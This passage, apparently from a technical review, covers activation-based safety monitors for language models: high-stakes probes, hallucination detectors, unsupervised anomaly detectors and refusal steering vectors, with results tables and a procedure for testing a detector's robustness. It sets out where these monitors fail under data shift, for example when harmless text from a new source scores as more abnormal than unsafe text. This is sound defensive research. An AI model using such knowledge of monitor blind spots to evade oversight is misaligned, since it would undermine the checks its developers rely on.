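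A small number of labelled examples from the new setting can also help. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect high-stakes prompts, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and low-stakes training prompts. On six outside data sets, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target data set improved the probe's ranking of prompts. Training on the old and new data together worked better than training on the new data alone, even with 256 new examples.

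### Text the model did not write

Researchers often train a probe on text that another model wrote, because labelling each model's own output is expensive. This seems to do little harm when the probe detects hallucinations (false content presented as fact). In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a detector for Mistral-Small-24B performed almost equally well whether its training text came from Mistral or from Llama 3.1 8B, with a difference in AUROC of at most 0.02.

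The kind of text mattered more than who wrote it. When tested on long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones, and adding more short answers didn't close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones.

*HACK* (2025) suggests limits to this transfer, since a probe trained on data that wasn't specific to the model was worse at detecting that model's own hallucinations. The two results may differ because Obeso and colleagues used web searches to label names, dates and similar details as true or false, which gives labels that don't depend on the model. A label for an error that a model makes despite knowing the answer depends on what that model knows.

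Some detectors apply a probe to the activations of an observer model, which reads text written by another model. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a linear probe of this kind lost little accuracy when transferred between two collections of news articles. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), observer probes tested on a new data set reached an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The training data also included summaries, so training on a task doesn't guarantee transfer to new data for that task.

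### Detectors fitted only to safe data

One way to avoid depending on known kinds of harm is to use no harmful examples at all. An anomaly detector describes safe activations and flags whatever lies far from them. The classic version uses the Mahalanobis distance and raises an alarm when

(h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m) > τ

This is the customer-service alarm, but with h − m instead of the difference in means. It needs a location, a scale and a threshold but no contrast, so the safe data alone define what counts as normal.

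Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested such detectors on six models, with about 206,000 safe examples for each. Their simplest new method converts activations into sparse autoencoder features and groups the safe examples into clusters. It scores a new example by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, counting only the features that are most often active in safe data. In Llama 3 8B, the results were:

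| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.913 | 40.9% |
| Clustered features | 0.937 | 45.7% |
| Probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.972 | 90.5% |

The trained probe and the anomaly detectors have similar AUROCs, but at a usable threshold the probe catches about twice as many unsafe cases. The test also favoured the anomaly detectors, because their reference data included safe examples from the same benchmarks as the unsafe ones.

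Chen and colleagues then added everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help, two kinds of harmless text that the reference data lacked. The clustered method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. For three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning the method usually scored harmless text as more abnormal than unsafe text. The two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. An attack at (50, 5) has a squared distance of 9 from the pooled mean, while harmless text at (50, 6), on a new subject, has a squared distance of 16.

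Labelling 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data was enough to repair the detector. Unsafe and new harmless examples tended to fall in different clusters, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores separately within each cluster. This raised AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986, compared with 0.953 to 0.981 for the trained probe. But the repair uses labelled unsafe examples, which the method was meant to do without. The new harmless examples also came from the same two sources as the test data, so text from a third source could cause the same failure.

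### Steering vectors and the model's own training data

Adding a steering vector requires no mean, covariance or threshold, but a shift in the mean or spread of the activations can still make the previously chosen strength too weak or too strong. If the concept's direction changes, the vector itself is wrong. Tan and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that steering vectors can affect different inputs very differently, stop working when prompts change, or push behaviour the wrong way.

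Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (*Genesis Steering*, 2026) tested whether vectors work better if the contrast examples come from the model's own fine-tuning data. They used Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. As a control they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but undisclosed fine-tuning data. For each of seven safety data sets, they built a difference-in-means vector from 128 requests with refusals and 128 with compliant answers.

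The researchers then steered each model in both directions. They scored a vector by averaging the share of harmful requests it could make the model answer and the share of harmless requests it could make the model refuse. A prompt counted if any tested steering strength worked.

| Source of contrast examples | In Tülu's fine-tuning data | Score on Tülu | Score on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
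| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of training | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On Tülu, the three data sets from its fine-tuning averaged 0.066 higher than the other four. On Llama, which isn't known to have trained on any of them, the advantage was larger, at 0.090. Those three data sets therefore seem to make better contrast sets in general. In the closest comparison, between the two CoCoNot rows, the examples Tülu had trained on did no better than those it hadn't.

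Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to identify likely training examples. They pooled the seven data sets and ranked the examples by membership scores, which estimate whether a model saw a text in training. They built vectors from the 128 highest-ranked examples of each kind, from the 128 lowest-ranked, and from ten random subsets of the same size.

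| Examples used | Score on Tülu | Score on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.974 to 0.979 | 0.489 to 0.885 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.941 to 0.973 | 0.915 to 0.937 |
| Random subsets, average and range | 0.966 (0.949 to 0.981) | 0.943 (0.929 to 0.965) |
| Whole pool | 0.973 | 0.950 |

On Tülu, the highest-ranked examples did slightly better than the average of the random subsets but stayed within their range. On Llama, they did worse than every random subset. Using the whole pool worked nearly as well as the best selection on Tülu and better than any selection on Llama.

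Bodin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for selecting examples that are probably from the training data. Suppose half the pool comes from the training data, and selection keeps 80% of those examples and 10% of the others. The share of outside examples falls from 50% to 11%, which cuts the error they add to each group's mean by 78%. But if outside examples shift the refusal and compliance means equally, the shift cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other, so there is no error for selection to correct. The argument also assumes that selection doesn't change the average of the training examples or of the outside examples, which can fail if examples in a particular style score higher.

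The experiments cover only refusal, at one layer, in two models that share the same base model. They support choosing contrast data by testing the resulting vectors, but give little reason to prefer examples just because the model was trained on them.

### Testing a direction under several reference sets

A developer can check how much a direction depends on its reference data before relying on it:

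1. **Vary one choice at a time.** Recompute the direction with several contrast sets, then with several means and covariances. Also recompute it on random subsets of one data set to measure ordinary sampling noise.
2. **Compare the directions.** If cosines between data sets are much lower than cosines between random subsets, the choice of data set matters. For probes, also compute the correlation between their scores on data from the intended use, as Ying and colleagues did.
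3. **Hold out whole data sets.** Build the direction and threshold without one data set, then measure false alarms, detections and AUROC on it. Repeat this for every data set.
4. **Try the cheapest repair first.** Adjust the threshold, then re-estimate the mean and covariance, then add a few dozen labelled examples. The first repair that works indicates what changed.
5. **Compare behaviour.** Steer or ablate with each version of the direction on the held-out data, and measure the intended effect, side effects and any loss of coherence.

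The behavioural test is still needed even when the cosine is high. In the two-coordinate example, the directions (2, 1) and (12, 1) have a cosine of 0.93, but groups that differed by (12, 1) were still easy to tell apart after erasing the concept with (2, 1).

Fomin's method for finding unstable features makes the third step more informative. For each data set, it divides a feature's weight in a probe trained without that data set by its weight in the probe trained on all the data, then keeps the lowest ratio. If a weight of 2 becomes 1.9, 1.8 and −0.4 when different data sets are left out, the lowest ratio is −0.2, so the feature's apparent link to harm depends on a single data set. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features in Fomin's probes were unstable in this way.

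Averages can hide such failures, so each data set needs its own result. When David and Fomin added an instruction to read the message carefully, Llama's average AUROC barely changed, but on one data set it fell from 0.83 to 0.63. A developer who uses these results to choose a reference set also needs another data set, held out until the choice is made, to estimate how well the chosen set will work.
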